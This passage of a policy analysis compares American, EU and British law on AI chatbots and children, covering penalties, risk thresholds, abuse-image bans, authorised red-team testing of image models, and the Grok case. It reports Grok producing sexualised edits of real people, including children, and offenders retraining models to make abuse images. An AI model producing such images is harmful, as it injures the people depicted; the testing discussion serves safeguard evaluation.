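A court probably wouldn't order a $250 billion penalty, since the figures are maximums and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. But a company can't plan sensibly around a range this wide. The lowest figure is trivial for a large company, and a company that feared the highest might exclude minors in New York.

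The law also applies only to users who are physically in the state, which has about 6% of the American population. If the chatbot's users were spread evenly across the country, about three of the 50 outputs would occur there each month, for a maximum of $75,000, which is a small sum for a company with 10 million young users.

The figure of 50 covers outputs that the company itself forbids. The count would be much higher for milder features such as flattery, which New York also prohibits. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a flattering remark to a child, such as "what a brilliant question", there would be 500,000 a month across all users and about 30,000 in New York. At $25,000 each, the maximum would be $750 million a month. The maximum for each violation is the same for flattery as for encouraging suicide, although a court can impose less.

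California's law is similarly uncertain because it does not define an "affected child". If the company had been negligent and only the children who received the 50 outputs were affected, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 a month. If the violation was the failure to take reasonable measures, a prosecutor might argue that it affected every child who used the chatbot, which would raise the maximum to $50 billion.

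Rare outputs are also difficult for officials to find. An investigator who held 10,000 test conversations would expect to see about ten flattering remarks, but would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing an output that occurs once in 10 million. New York's law requires no testing or reporting that would reveal the rare output, so the attorney general would have to rely on complaints, leaks or a demand for the company's records. New York's rule will therefore probably have the most effect on features that companies deliberately build in and testers can easily reproduce, such as a chatbot that claims to miss the child.

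## European and British law on services used by children

The European Union and Britain rely mainly on broad laws about AI systems and online services, whereas California and New York wrote laws specifically about chatbots. Each of the European and British laws combines a near-prohibition with a general duty to keep risk at an acceptable or proportionate level.

| | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act | Britain's Online Safety Act |
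|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | AI systems and models | Online platforms and search engines | Services where users share content, search services and pornography providers |
| Closest to zero | Bans on certain AI practices | Ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling | Systems "designed to prevent" children from seeing the worst content |
| Threshold | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures | "Proportionate" measures |
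| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, usually whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting children

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break the ban without intending to, because a harmful effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky physical challenges in return for digital rewards.

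The prohibition contains its own thresholds, because a regulator must decide what counts as "material" distortion and "significant" harm. One prohibited output in 10 million conversations probably isn't exploitation. Designing a companion chatbot to use a 12-year-old's loneliness to keep the child talking might be exploitation, but the regulator would have to link that design to significant harm, which is hard when the harm is emotional dependence.

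### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets an acceptable-risk standard for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then eliminate or reduce them through design "as far as technically feasible", and add controls for those it can't eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

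The provider makes that judgement first. For most high-risk systems, including those used in education, it also checks its own compliance without an outside body. National authorities can investigate and disagree. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments adopted this year give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The EU AI Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose themselves, but they must define these in advance so that they can't pick a pass mark after seeing the results. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the detail, and their slow progress was a main reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

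As written, the AI Act's duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible is stricter than Britain's ALARP test because it doesn't mention cost. Cost may still matter, since a provider could argue that a small remaining risk is "acceptable" under the Act because the remedy is expensive. The Act also has no equivalent of Britain's upper limits on the risk of death, so an inspector has no official number to compare with the company's estimate.

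Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18. It does not require a fixed extra safety margin for children, like the tenfold one in American pesticide law. A provider could comply by recording that it considered children and found its ordinary safeguards sufficient, though an authority could challenge that reasoning.

### Ordinary chatbots and the new dates

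Most chatbots aren't high-risk under the Act. That category depends mainly on a system's purpose, and high-risk purposes include marking exams, deciding school admissions and screening job applicants. Software that grades a child's essays must therefore meet Article 9, but a companion chatbot that the child talks to every night normally doesn't have to. The companion is still subject to the bans in Article 5 and must make clear that it is an AI. Developers of the most powerful underlying models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but that duty concerns large-scale harm and sets no limit on harm to an individual child.

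The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the date for the new bans.

| Rule | Applies from |
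|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans, including one on AI for making intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in education | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 9 for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

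The last row could apply to AI toys, but only those that need an outside body's approval under product-safety law. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems on sale before the deadline, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches an exam-marking system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 9 for years, though systems used by public authorities must comply by a final deadline.

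Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the ban on intimate images in the deal negotiators reached in May covers AI systems "specifically intended" to create them. If a regulator reads those words narrowly, the ban will apply more easily to an app that advertises fake nudes than to a general image generator that sometimes makes them.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. It does not apply to most small companies. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

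The guidelines ask each platform to review the risks to minors on its own service. They recommend making minors' accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage heavy use, such as autoplay and notifications at night. They do not accept a typed birthdate as a sufficient age check where the platform needs to know a user's age. They advise companies not to activate built-in chatbots automatically or steer minors towards them, and to make the chatbots easy to turn off.

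This advice is in tension with another part of Article 28, which says platforms don't have to collect extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. A platform can ease the tension by giving every user the protections meant for children, an option New York's and California's laws also allow.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties. They must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors, adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can use these duties against designs that encourage compulsive use. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot designed to keep children talking, if the law covers the chatbot.

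The law's weak point is its limited coverage of chatbots. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, so private conversations with a chatbot don't meet the definition. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and a chatbot inside a social network is covered by the network's duties. The main chatbot case of 2026 concerned a chatbot inside a social network, Grok on X.

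### Britain's Online Safety Act

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children, taking account of different age groups. Companies had to finish the first assessments by 24 July 2025, and the duties to act on them began the next day.

For the most serious content that is still legal, the law comes close to a zero-harm target. A company must use "proportionate systems and processes designed to prevent" children of any age from encountering pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The duty is to run a suitable system, so one failure isn't automatically a breach. For other harmful content, such as bullying or violent material, the company must protect the age groups it judges to be at risk.

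Whether a measure is proportionate depends on what the risk assessment finds and on the company's size and capacity. A child using a small company's companion app may therefore get weaker protection than a child using a large company's product, even if the small app is more dangerous. Britain's workplace rules are stricter on this point, because a poor employer must meet the same standard as a rich one.

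Ofcom, which enforces the law, has published codes with more than 40 measures for protecting children. These include effective age checks, filtering of recommended content and a named person accountable for children's safety. The law treats a company that adopts the relevant measures as complying. A company may use other methods, but it must then explain how they meet the duty. This gives companies certainty but little legal reason to go beyond the codes.

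In November 2026, Ofcom added measures to its rules that require services to keep suspected suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The measures would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Because they cover suspected content, a company can act before anyone has confirmed that a post is harmful. Feeds will also leave out some harmless posts, but a child loses little when that happens.

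### Which chatbots the British law covers

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the live internet or lets users share content with each other. It also covers services such as Character.AI, where users publish chatbots for others to use. A separate part of the Act requires age checks on services that generate pornographic images. But a standalone chatbot that writes its own answers and has no sharing feature is mostly outside the Act, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by the culture and digital department (DCMS).

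Companies can have different legal duties for two chatbots built on the same model because only one has a search feature. A company could remove search to avoid the law, which would not make the chatbot safer and might make it less accurate.

The gap affects many children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children are more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that both groups use them for companionship.

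In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers the power to close part of the gap. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation, subject to a vote in both Houses. According to DCMS, providers would then have to assess the risks from illegal content and reduce the risks they identified. Ofcom could fine providers that failed to do so, as it can with social networks. The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026 and plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

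The new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Encouraging suicide can be a crime, so the regulations could cover a chatbot that does so. But praising extreme dieting or telling a child not to make other friends is usually legal, and section 248 does not let ministers extend the duties that protect children from legal but harmful content. A standalone companion chatbot could therefore comply with the planned rules and still make a 12-year-old dependent on it, a risk that California's and New York's laws address directly.

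Another section of the same Act may improve the evidence about deaths. It requires coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless they have no duty to investigate it or the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom could then order companies to preserve information about what the child did online. The evidence would then depend less on families finding the conversations and coming forward. Most of the section was not yet in force when the government's legislation website last updated its text.

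### Fines and effects

Ofcom's early fines were far below the maximum, and several concerned age checks for pornography. It fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. It also fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check ages on its AI site for making fake nude images. These cases were easier to prove than a failure to protect children from harmful conversations, because an investigator can visit a site and see whether it asks for proof of age.

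It is hard to find out what children now encounter online. Ofcom reported that British visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in the three months after age checks became compulsory in July 2025. Daily use of VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, more than doubled at first and then partly fell. The checks changed behaviour, but the figures combine adults and children. Some of the missing visitors may have been adults who refused to show identification, and some children may have moved to sites that ignore the law.

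There is no comparable before-and-after evidence for chatbots. The law covers only some of them, and a regulator can't browse private conversations the way it can browse a website. A fair test would ask the same children, before and after a new rule, what chatbots had told them.

### Where the law sets zero

British law allows no amount of child sexual abuse material. Making, possessing or sharing such images is a crime, whether a camera or an AI model produced them. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the AI images often show real children, including existing victims, and that offenders use them for grooming and blackmail.

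An absolute ban suits abuse images better than it suits chatbots in general, because the images have no legitimate use for the public and the public loses nothing if they are banned. A rule that no chatbot may ever give a child bad advice would also remove a great deal of useful advice.

The ban has not brought the number of images close to zero. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government reports this as a rise of 26,385%, which implies 13 videos the year before. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and nobody knows how much material there would be without the ban.

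Offenders often take an ordinary AI model and retrain it to produce abuse images. Until 2026, the retrained models were not themselves illegal in Britain. The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply one, punishable by up to five years in prison, but this part of the Act had not taken effect by August 2026. The offence covers tools "made or adapted" to produce abuse images, and the government says it will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. The law bans the images outright but does not ban a general model merely because it could produce them.

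### Why developers could not test

The ban on abuse images also makes it legally risky for developers to test their safeguards. To check whether a model will refuse to produce such an image, a developer has to ask it for one. If the model complies, the developer has created an illegal image and may have committed a serious crime. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), a Home Office minister wrote that developers therefore "cannot identify when safeguards fail". Without any tests, the rule of thumb for tests that find no failures, 3 ÷ *n*, puts no limit on the failure rate.

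Tests for other harms don't usually raise this problem. A researcher may lawfully ask a chatbot for a reply that encourages suicide, because the British offence requires an intention to encourage someone.

Britain's solution is to let ministers authorise testers. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows regulations that give authorised people a defence if they create illegal material while testing what an AI system can do. The section also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government wants to be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

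The exception lets authorised testers create a few illegal images under strict control in order to prevent many more. Suppose that a model's safeguards fail on one in 10,000 deliberate attempts to get an abuse image, and that users will make 10 million such attempts over the next year. They would obtain about 1,000 images. An authorised tester who made 30,000 attempts would expect to create about three, which would be enough to reveal the fault. A rule that nobody may create such an image in any circumstance would forbid this testing.

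Testers working under the exception might misuse or leak the images, and the work might harm staff who have to see them. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. A UK government policy paper defends keeping the power to create an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions.

The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers write them and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers appear to have made none by early December, so a British developer who ran such a test would still risk prosecution. A British authorisation would not prevent prosecution in another country, and most of the largest AI companies are American.

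Testing would also be voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be compulsory. Her position is persuasive, because the companies most likely to volunteer are those that already take the risk seriously. The planned duty to assess illegal content could put some pressure on the others to test, since an assessment without any tests would be weak. Neither measure would do much about offenders who retrain a model on their own computers, where the developer's safeguards no longer apply.

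### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed or barely dressed. The research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images it analysed showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. These figures do not measure how many of the images were illegal.

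Some of the images Grok reportedly produced were sexualised pictures of children. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Among other things, it is examining whether the company updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The images may break an absolute ban, but X's own duty under the Online Safety Act is largely about process, so Ofcom will examine what the company knew and did as well as what Grok produced.

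X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers and blocked users from making such images in places where they are illegal. The subscriber limit made users easier to identify but did not make the tools safer. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open. Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, almost eleven months later. Britain's data-protection regulator also began an inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

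The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU.

The ban on testing is a poor excuse for what happened. X could have found much of the problem lawfully by asking Grok to undress photographs of consenting adults. If Grok had readily complied, X would have had strong reason to suspect that it might do the same with photographs of children.

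Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images on a social network. Grok is also available as a separate service, which DCMS acknowledges Ofcom could not investigate in the same way. Whichever version produced an illegal image of a child, the person who requested it could face prosecution, but only the version on X clearly gave the company a duty to assess the risk beforehand.
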